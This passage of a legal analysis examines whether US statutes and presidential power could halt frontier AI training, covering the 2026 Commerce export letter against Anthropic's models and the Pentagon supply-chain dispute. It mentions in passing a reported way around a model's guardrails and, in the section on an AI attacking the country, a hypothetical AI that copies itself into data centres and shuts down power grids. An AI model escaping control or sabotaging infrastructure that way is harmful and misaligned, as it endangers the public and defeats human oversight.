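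The government also argued that if the President may "compel" at one extreme and "prohibit" at the other, he must be able to choose something milder in between. The Court answered that a tariff differs in kind from every power on the list because it raises revenue.

None of this reasoning weakens the legal basis for an outright prohibition. "Prohibit" is one of the nine verbs, and the Court gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the verbs authorize. Justice Gorsuch, concurring, noted that IEEPA allows greater restrictions than tariffs. The text therefore lets a President forbid a foreign deal altogether but not put a 1% tax on it, although that looks odd as policy.

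Two passages in Part II-B would nonetheless help a developer. In one, the Court described each verb as a way of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An American company training a model at home for American customers is not a foreign actor and is not engaged in foreign commerce. But the sentence is only a description in a case about tariffs, and the words "foreign commerce" don't appear in the part of the Act that lists the powers, so it reinforces the foreign-interest requirement and probably doesn't create a separate test.

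The other passage compares IEEPA with a trade statute that lets the President take such action "as he deems necessary". The Court noted that IEEPA contains no such sweeping language. Section 101(a) of the Defense Production Act contains similar language, but it lacks a verb that fits the order, as IEEPA has. A government lawyer would therefore have no single statute that supplies both the verb and the discretion.

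### Four developers under IEEPA

**Foreign shareholders.** If the developer is American but partly owned by foreigners, as OpenAI is partly owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, the government would stress the words "any interest". Treasury regulations define an interest as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze an Illinois charity's assets, reasoning that a foreign interest depends on who benefits from the property, not who holds legal title.

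The developer would reply that the company, not its shareholders, owns the chips. The Supreme Court drew that distinction in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), though under a different statute. The more persuasive reply is that nearly every large listed company has some foreign shareholders, so if one foreign-owned share were enough, a President could declare an emergency and prohibit almost any business activity in the country. A court would look hard for a narrower reading. The government's case would be stronger if the foreign stake were larger, and a developer could weaken that case by buying the investor out.

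IEEPA works best against an American developer that rents computing power abroad. The data centre and perhaps the chips are foreign-owned, so the lease is a transaction in foreign property. The President could forbid the developer to use the data centre, even if US courts had no jurisdiction over its owner. He would still have to connect the ban to the threat he had declared, and the developer could avoid the ban by moving the training run to the United States.

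If Americans own the developer, the building and the chips, the foreign-interest requirement blocks clauses 1 and 2. The chips probably came from Taiwan, but the manufacturer's interest in them ended with the sale. The President could block imports of new chips, which is a conventional use of IEEPA, but a developer could still finish a run on the chips already installed. An import ban would also deprive hospitals, banks and the armed forces of new chips.

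**Publication of model weights.** Anyone with enough computing power can run a model from its weights, so publishing them gives foreigners access and would violate clause 3. The Berman Amendment is a serious obstacle because a downloadable file of numbers looks like information in a new format. The government would answer that weights work more like a machine than a publication. It would also have to identify a foreigner who has an interest in the file before anyone has downloaded it.

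A computing threshold would raise no special difficulty. A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 relies on IEEPA to bar Americans from certain investments in Chinese developers whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train. But that rule involves a foreign party, the Chinese developer, while the model order would often apply where there is none.

### What export controls reach

The Export Control Reform Act doesn't require an emergency. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers it through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use something.

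Commerce can require a licence when such an item moves in one of these ways:

- from the United States to another country (an export)
- from one foreign country to another (a re-export)
- to a new user or use within a single foreign country (an in-country transfer)
- to a foreign person inside the United States, if the item is technology or source code (a deemed export)

The deemed export rule treats disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Showing a controlled chip design to a Chinese engineer in California counts as sending it to China, unless the engineer is a lawful permanent resident.

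The Act also lets Commerce control the activities of Americans anywhere in the world, but only those related to listed subjects, including nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence. In October 2022 Commerce used this power to require Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if no American items were involved.

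Finally, Commerce can tell a company by private letter that a particular transaction now needs a licence. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, without public notice or comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually about specific customers.

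These controls do not reach purely domestic training. A developer that trains a model on its own chips in Virginia, employs only citizens and permanent residents and keeps the weights on site does not export, re-export or transfer anything. An "in-country transfer" must take place within a foreign country. The government's closest argument would be that training a model that could help design a biological weapon is an activity relating to biological weapons, and so falls under its power over Americans' activities. However, the Act covers activities relating to "specific" weapons, and a general-purpose model is not a weapon.

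Few leading developers have a purely American workforce, though, which gives Commerce some leverage. If it required licences for the technology used in training runs above 10^27 operations and then refused them, foreign researchers would have to leave those projects. Training would become slower and more expensive but remain legal. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) warns that even a control on weights alone would bar some of the people best able to fix a dangerous model from working on it, and would make foreign talent very hard to recruit.

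The export rules generally don't cover software and technology that a company has made freely available to the public. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced models to the control list, but Commerce announced that May that it would rescind the rule and has not enforced it. Even that rule did not require a licence for open-weight models, because nobody can contain a file after its release, as Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. But the exemption for published material is in a regulation, which Commerce could rewrite. A developer would then have to rely on the First Amendment.

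| Case | IEEPA | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign shareholders | Arguable if the stake is large | Only if the investor receives controlled technology |
| Foreign data centre | Strong, because the lease involves foreign property | Strong for chips and weights sent abroad |
| Wholly domestic lab | Only new chip imports | Only access by foreign staff |
| Publication of weights | The Berman Amendment probably protects it | Current regulations exempt it, but Commerce could change them |

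### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable is its public version, with extra guardrails. Within days Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, told the government about a way around Fable's guardrails.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company refused. Anthropic says the method was narrow, exposed only minor flaws and also worked on other companies' public models. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told a House committee in July that a phone call had not prompted the government to act and that it had made its own assessment of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

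At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model, and for any release to a foreign person inside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was to last until Commerce issued another letter, and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

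Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, says officials feared that China or Russia might use the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

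More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts soon asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent him twelve questions, which appear in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence supported the restriction, what criteria would end it, and whether Commerce had followed the Act's interagency and public-notice process for emerging technologies. In July, Kessler confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed Commerce's letter and said the law did not require them to.

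The government retreated in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the restriction on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but kept it on Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards and releases for these and future models. Commerce had thus used a licence requirement on two existing models to obtain commitments that also covered future ones.

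One customer, the American legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued to have the order vacated. Legion had employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5. It filed *Legion LegalTech Corp. v. United States* in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it argued that the government had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA. It also claimed that Fable and its answers were informational materials. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. No court ruled on whether the letter was lawful.

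### Whether access to a model is an export

If the case had continued, Commerce would have had to defend several new positions, including that a model itself is controlled technology. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the department had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, this way. Technology is by definition information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item.

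The larger difficulty was the word "release". A person who uses Fable over the internet sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the bureau did not count merely potential access to technology as a release in a 2016 rule.

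Commerce's best answer is that access can, over time, transfer part of what the weights contain through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the Harvard essay's comparison with ordinary software is awkward for the government. Engineers can laboriously work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

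Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, under which some individual answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves technology. Users do receive the answers, so this theory avoids the problem of release. But it would justify requiring a licence only for dangerous answers, and the June letter covered every answer, including help with a spreadsheet. To defend a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

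The letter's scope was also hard to reconcile with the military-intelligence rule it relied on. That rule applies to named countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the licence requirement covered every foreign person, even Canadians. Mayer Brown calls that combination unprecedented.

Challengers could also argue that Congress would not be considering new powers if existing law already granted them. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks that power now. Judges usually give little weight to a bill that has not become law, since its supporters may only have wanted to remove doubt. The same caution applies to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), which says Commerce had to "awkwardly use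 an export law" against Anthropic. It announces the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm.

A President defending clause 3 would be in a stronger position if Commerce published a control on models above 10^27 operations instead of sending secret letters. Commerce could do this, as Mayer Brown suggests, through a temporary category that the regulations provide for items not yet on the control list. A published control on weights would have a strong legal basis. A control on remote access would still face the argument over "release", but the same rule would apply to every developer. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

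But those tools limit only dissemination. After 12 June 2026, Anthropic could not let a foreign customer use Fable 5 without a licence, but the restriction did not stop its American staff from training a more capable model.

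## Other statutes, procurement and the President's own constitutional power

IEEPA and the export controls do not reach purely domestic training. To stop it, a President could invoke older statutes on communications, nuclear secrets and consumer protection, use the government's power as a customer, or rely directly on the Constitution.

### Communications, nuclear secrets and consumer protection

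Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is narrower than its reputation as an internet "kill switch", which Gigafact's *Does president have broad powers over communications networks during wars and emergencies* describes. It is also narrower than JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) suggests in presenting its powers as available in wartime or a national emergency. Section 706(c) lets the President close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or another national emergency. Section 706(d) lets him close "any facility or station for wire communication", but under the U.S. Code he must first proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States". Data centres reach their customers mainly by cable, so an ordinary emergency declaration would not be enough.

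If the President proclaimed a threat of war, he could probably cut a data centre off from the internet. That would end foreign access to a model (clause 3 of the model order) and much of the cloud trade (clause 2). His power to stop training on site is less certain. The government might call the whole building a wire facility because a cluster passes signals among thousands of chips by cable, but that reading would also cover any office with a computer network. A company that willfully disobeyed would face a fine of at most $5,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 47, §606*, unless it meant to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. President Roosevelt issued an order on the control of radio stations three days after Pearl Harbor, and Truman revoked it in 1947. No President has used the section against a computing facility.

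The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 controls "Restricted Data", which includes "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. Lawyers call this data "born secret" because the Act restricts it even if a private person worked it out without government help. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop a disclosure. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a federal judge barred a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, though the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

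The Energy Department could argue that a model able to reproduce nuclear bomb designs contains Restricted Data, so nobody without a security clearance may handle it. That would stop the model's release and perhaps most work on it. But the Act restricts a subject, not the amount of computing that the model order limits, so a developer could remove nuclear physics from its training data and still train a model with 10^27 operations.

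Legal writers also propose the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", as an existing source of federal authority over AI. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The commission can make a company destroy a model. In 2021 it settled with the photo app Everalbum, which had misled users about facial recognition, and the settlement required the company to delete the models it had trained on their photos. The act would be harder to use against a model still in training, which has no consumers. The commission would have to show that the training itself was likely to injure consumers, and it would normally have to do so company by company.

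### Terms for federal contractors

The government may choose whom it buys from and on what terms, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940). The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 lets the President issue policies that he "considers necessary" to carry out the Act, whose purpose is an "economical and efficient system" of government purchasing. He could direct agencies to put this invented clause in their contracts:

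> The contractor shall not carry out, or supply computing power for, a training run of more than 10^27 operations.

The clause would reach most of the major AI companies. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. But the clause would not bind a start-up that sold nothing to the government, and a contractor could escape it by giving up federal work.

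Trump tried similar pressure on the states in December 2025, when he told agencies to look for grants they could withhold from states with AI laws he disliked. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, thought this the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation, but he also quoted the view that California and New York could afford to lose the money. The largest developers could also afford to lose $200 million, which is small next to what they earn elsewhere.

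The contractor vaccine cases limit what such a clause may demand. In September 2021 President Biden used the 1949 Act to require federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19, arguing that the rule was efficient because vaccinated workers would miss fewer days. Appeals courts for the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits ruled against him. In reasoning separate from the major questions doctrine, the Sixth Circuit said the Act seeks efficiency in the government's purchasing system rather than efficiency within the contractors' own operations. The Eleventh Circuit held that the Act's statement of purpose does not grant power, so a presidential directive must carry out one of the Act's working provisions. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate but vacated its ruling after Biden ended the requirement in 2023.

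The government would prefer the older test from *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), in which the D.C. Circuit let President Carter require contractors to follow his wage and price guidelines. That test requires only a close enough connection to economy and efficiency, but it would still be hard to meet. Lower wages and prices plausibly make government purchases cheaper, but a ban on a contractor's private training runs doesn't, and it might leave the government buying worse models.

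A narrower clause would be safe. Agencies could refuse to buy any model trained above the threshold, or buy one only after an outside audit, because those terms concern the product. The developer could still train the model and sell it to everyone else.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The federal government's most aggressive use of its buying power against a frontier developer began as a dispute over contract terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those as well. He said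 that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and exclude it from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the department's national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, could support exclusion from all federal contracts, according to Lawfare. Lawfare found only one earlier public use of either power.

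Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that § 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, so open disagreement over contract terms does not qualify. The threat to use the Defense Production Act counted against the government, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, and a few days later Hegseth called the company a danger to national security.

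The government also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. According to unrebutted evidence, reinstating the measures would have cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, far more than the Pentagon agreement was worth. A boycott by thousands of defense suppliers might well force a developer to stop training, but the government has now admitted that its power to choose its own suppliers does not let it organize such a boycott.

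The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other statute, upholding the § 4713 designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Section 4713 covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, Anthropic's motives did not matter. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. The department may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the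 government.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into "one that presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

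Even if the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, it would be a poor basis for a halt. The risk under § 4713 has to concern the product the government is buying, and training a different, larger model does not manipulate that product. The only penalty is the loss of defense work, and Anthropic still released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three months after the designation.

Judge Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had no constitutional or statutory power to make agencies stop using its technology. She held that the few procurement laws Anthropic had cited in passing did not show that he had clearly exceeded his own constitutional authority. But Trump gave that directive to his own agencies, and the leading case on orders to private companies is *Youngstown*.

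### The steel seizure and Jackson's categories

In April 1952, hours before a planned national steel strike, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over and run most of the country's steel mills. Truman said that a stoppage would endanger troops in Korea. The government argued that the President's constitutional powers, taken together, authorized the seizure. It did not rely on the seizure statutes, whose conditions it had not met.

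The Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3. Justice Black, writing for the Court, found that neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution authorized the seizure. Being Commander in Chief did not entitle Truman to seize private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. His power to carry out the laws did not authorize the seizure either, because he had set the policy himself, and setting it was Congress's job.

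Courts now rely more on Justice Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential acts by their relation to what Congress has done:

- **Congress has authorized the act.** The President's power is at its greatest, because he has his own powers and all that Congress can delegate.
- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The President can rely only on his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may share authority. The result may depend on events more than on legal theory.
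- **The act conflicts with what Congress wants.** His power is at its "lowest ebb". He wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the category where presidential power is at its "lowest ebb", because Congress had passed other procedures for handling labor disputes. Congress had also rejected an amendment in 1947 that would have allowed emergency seizures.

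### Where the model order falls

If a court found that the Defense Production Act or IEEPA authorized the model order, the President would be in Jackson's strongest category. The claim of inherent power would matter only if neither statute authorized the order.

If Congress had never addressed the subject, the order would be in the zone of twilight, and the government would cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). The Court in that case let the President suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the Tehran hostages, although no statute specifically authorized it. But the Court relied on a long history of Presidents settling claims with foreign governments while Congress accepted the practice. Presidents have no comparable history of stopping private research at home, and even the wartime closure of the gold mines rested on a statute, so the order would probably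 fail.

If Congress considered a halt power and did not pass it, the effect on the order would depend on how the proposal failed. If the AI Kill Switch Act expires without a vote when the current Congress ends in January 2027, the order would probably stay in the zone of twilight. If Congress instead voted down a halt power and enacted mandatory safety testing in its place, it would have done roughly what it did in 1947, and the order would fall to the lowest ebb.

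A challenger could argue that the order already falls into Youngstown's third category, where the President acts against the will of Congress. Congress has attached conditions to the President's economic powers, including IEEPA's foreign-interest requirement and the findings in section 101(b) of the Defense Production Act, and in 1953 it let the power to requisition property lapse. On this view, a President who cannot meet the conditions and relies on the Constitution instead is doing what Truman did when he seized the steel mills. The government would reply that a limit on one power is not a ban on every other. That reply is stronger for IEEPA, which deals with foreign threats, than for the Defense Production Act, which regulates the same chips and buildings as the order.

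Only Congress can create a federal crime, so an order based solely on the President's constitutional power would carry no fine or prison term. To enforce it, the government would have to ask a court for an injunction or send people to switch off the machines.

### If an AI system is attacking the country

The case for relying on the President's own constitutional power is strongest when an attack is already happening. Suppose an AI system has copied itself into several American data centres and is shutting down power grids, and the President orders the military to disconnect those buildings and cut their electricity.

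The President would have good authority to use force against an AI system that was attacking the grid. In the *Prize Cases* (1863) the Supreme Court upheld Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, which he had begun before Congress met, and wrote that a President must resist force without waiting for legislation. The attackers in that case were rebels, so the enemy need not be a foreign state. An AI system acting on nobody's orders would be a new kind of attacker, but a judge is unlikely to stop the President from defending the grid because the system's legal status is unsettled. He could also proclaim a threat of war and use section 706(d) of the Communications Act to close the network connections, which would give him statutory authority for that part of the operation. The owners might get no compensation for their losses, because the Court held in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) that the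 government owed nothing for oil depots the Army had destroyed in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese.

Those arguments are weaker when the President applies them to the model order. Disconnecting the infected buildings targets the machines doing the damage, but a ban above 10^27 operations covers companies whose systems have attacked nobody. The ban is also a general rule about future conduct, and Justice Black thought only Congress could make such rules. The President's claim to act alone also rests largely on Congress being too slow. Congress may be too slow to stop an attack that lasts hours, but the model order lasts a year, and Congress authorized military force within a week of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

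An intermediate case would be a freeze of perhaps ten days on all large training runs while investigators checked whether other models had the same flaw. A court might accept it if the government could show a real chance that those models were already compromised. The model order would be much harder to present as an emergency defense, because clause 4 gives the Commerce Department time to write rules and consider exceptions.

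## Getting a challenge into court

A federal judge cannot rule on the order until someone brings a proper case. The challenger needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably remedy. They also need a legal basis for suing, and must sue the right defendant in the right court at the right time. A challenger who gets any of these wrong can lose even if the order is unlawful.

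### Who can sue

A frontier developer has the clearest standing, because clause 1 forbids something it wants to do. It would still need evidence of a planned run above 10^27 operations, such as a chip reservation or an approved budget. A start-up whose largest run uses 10^25 operations could not show that the order stops it from doing anything. A cloud company could sue too, since clause 2 costs it a sale, but section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects it if it complies, which gives it a reason not to sue.

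The order doesn't regulate chip suppliers, so a supplier would have to prove lost sales. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge emission rules that bound only carmakers, since fewer petrol cars predictably means lower fuel sales. Lost sales are harder to predict for chips, because a developer might buy just as many and use them for smaller runs or for answering customers' questions.

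An investor's suit would probably fail, because courts generally leave it to the company to sue over its own losses, even when those losses lower its share price. Customers can sue if they already depend on a covered model, as Legion LegalTech did in June 2026. They would have more trouble challenging clause 1, because nobody has yet trained the model they would lose. Similarly, a foreign engineer whom clause 3 shuts out of her own project has an obvious injury, but an academic who hopes to study a future model doesn't.

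To sue, a state must show a loss of its own. Missouri had standing in *Biden v. Nebraska* because cancelling student loans would have cost a loan company the state had created about $44 million a year in fees. A state whose public university had a contract for a covered run would be in a similar position. A state that merely expected less tax revenue from its technology companies would have a weaker claim to standing, since the Supreme Court warned in *United States v. Texas* (2023) against suits based on such indirect effects.

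### Whom to sue

Most challenges to federal policy use the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows suits over final agency action. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), a census case, that the President is not an agency. The Commerce Secretary had prepared the population figures, but the President took the last step in dividing House seats among the states, so there was no final agency action to review. The Court followed the same reasoning in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a challenge to the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard.

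The model order reverses that sequence. The President acts first, and the Secretary of Commerce then writes the rules that bind companies. Just Security's *After CASA*, which urges challengers to use the Administrative Procedure Act, cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* in the D.C. Circuit and *Nebraska v. Su* in the Ninth. Both rulings treat an agency's rules as reviewable even when the agency is only carrying out an executive order. A developer would therefore sue the Secretary, much as the steel companies sued Charles Sawyer. According to Lawfare's *NRC v. Texas and Nonstatutory Review of Executive Action*, any injunction would probably have to bind officials below the President anyway.

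A President could try to avoid a challenge to an agency's action by imposing the restrictions directly. In May 2025 the Department of Homeland Security revoked Harvard's permission to enroll international students, and Harvard quickly won a temporary order against the department. On 4 June Trump issued a proclamation barring those students from entering the country. Harvard amended its complaint to challenge the proclamation, and the judge blocked the executive branch from giving effect to it. The case continued, but Harvard could not rely on the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge the proclamation.

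### A claim against the Commerce rules

The Administrative Procedure Act is the better route when it is available, because a judge can then review Commerce's authority, procedure and reasons. The judge can also set aside an unlawful rule, possibly for everyone, whereas a suit outside the act ordinarily produces an injunction that protects only those who sued. However, the developer must wait for a final rule before suing under the act.

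Whether the route is open depends on the statute behind the rule. Section 709 of the Defense Production Act, *Public participation in rulemaking*, exempts regulations from the Administrative Procedure Act's procedural sections (5 U.S.C. 551 to 559) but not from its judicial review sections (5 U.S.C. 701 to 706). Congress seems to have kept judicial review deliberately. Until 1992, section 709 excluded everything done under the Defense Production Act from the whole Administrative Procedure Act, apart from one section on public information. Congress then rewrote it to exempt only regulations, and only from the procedural sections. A developer could therefore challenge Commerce's rules for clauses 1 and 2 in the ordinary way.

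Section 709 also requires Commerce to publish a proposed regulation, accept comments for at least 30 days and answer them in writing. Commerce can issue a temporary regulation without these steps if it publishes a finding that urgent and compelling circumstances make the wait impracticable, but it must still allow 30 days for comments before making the regulation final. A temporary ban on training has immediate legal consequences, which courts look for in deciding whether an agency's action is final. A developer could point to those consequences if the government argued that it cannot sue over a temporary regulation.

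The Export Control Reform Act goes much further. Its *Administrative procedure* section in the U.S. Code exempts Commerce's functions under the act from both the procedural sections of the Administrative Procedure Act and its judicial review provisions, sections 701 to 706, with two narrow exceptions. If Commerce carried out clause 3 through export controls, a developer could not use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge them. IEEPA has no comparable exemption, and the judges in the 2020 TikTok cases reviewed Commerce's IEEPA rules under the Administrative Procedure Act.

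This gives the government a reason to describe as much of the order as possible as an export control. A rule barring cloud companies from selling computing power to foreign customers might qualify, but a ban on training in Virginia would not. A developer could argue that merely citing the export statute does not mean Commerce is exercising a function under it.

### The ultra vires claim

A challenger who can't sue under the Administrative Procedure Act has to use an older kind of suit, which asks a judge to stop an official from acting outside the law. Lawyers call this an ultra vires ("beyond the powers") claim. In *American School of Magnetic Healing v. McAnnulty* (1902), the Supreme Court held that courts can generally give relief when an official's unlawful act injures someone. No statute has to authorize the suit, but when Congress has limited review of an agency's actions, judges apply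 a very demanding test.

The Supreme Court restated that test in *NRC v. Texas* in June 2025. Texas and Fasken, a private company, objected to a federal licence for storing nuclear waste in West Texas. The law allowed only parties to the licensing proceeding to seek review. Texas had never asked to join, and the commission had refused Fasken's request. They argued that they could sue anyway because the commission had no power to license such a site. The Court disagreed, saying that an ultra vires claim works only if the agency has gone completely outside the powers Congress gave it and has done something that a statute specifically forbids. The claim is also unavailable if Congress has provided another adequate way to get review or has closed off all review. The Court repeated an old comparison of such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football, and said that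 Texas and Fasken had presented an ordinary dispute about the agency's authority as an ultra vires claim.

The D.C. Circuit had already applied this test to export controls in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). FedEx objected to Commerce's policy of penalizing carriers that help with an illegal export even if they don't know it is illegal. FedEx argued for a more lenient test because Congress had withdrawn only review under the Administrative Procedure Act, not all review. The court refused because a more lenient test would restore the kind of suit Congress had taken away. A cloud company that unknowingly served a forbidden customer would face the same rule.

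Eleven days later, in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit ruled against a Xinjiang spinning mill that Commerce had put on a trade blacklist over forced labor. The mill pointed out that the provision creating the blacklist refers to threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, but not to human rights. The court answered that another provision lets Commerce take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the statute unless the law prohibits it, and it declined to infer a prohibition from the omission.

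This would badly damage the case against clause 3. The best objection to Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic was that using a model over the internet is not an export, as the bureau's own rules and advisory opinions suggest. But the D.C. Circuit doubted that an agency acts ultra vires by breaking its own regulations. It also gave no weight to a pending bill that would have expressly granted the disputed power, so the Remote Access Security Act would not help much. The Export Control Reform Act contains no sentence forbidding Commerce to control remote access, so a developer could persuade a judge that Commerce had misread the word "export" and still lose.

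Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, expects the end of Chevron deference to make agencies that rely on broad terms such as "national security", including Commerce's export bureau, more vulnerable to legal challenge. But *Loper Bright* interpreted section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, and the export statute exempts the bureau's actions from that section. A challenger might argue that the two D.C. Circuit rulings are out of date because they defined their test by comparison with Chevron, but the Supreme Court kept the test narrow in *NRC v. Texas*, a year after *Loper Bright*. A developer would do better to add a First Amendment claim, since the exemption does not clearly bar one and courts are more willing to review constitutional claims.

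### Suing over the President's own act

If the President enforced the order without any agency rules, the challenger would again need a suit outside the Administrative Procedure Act, though perhaps under a test that is easier to meet. Lawyers disagree about how much easier it would be. *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (Farah, 2025) reports that at least two legal experts thought the ruling might also limit challenges to presidential action. The Lawfare article, whose author works for an organization that publishes guides to this kind of litigation, argues that the case broke no new ground and that courts have long reviewed Presidents more freely.

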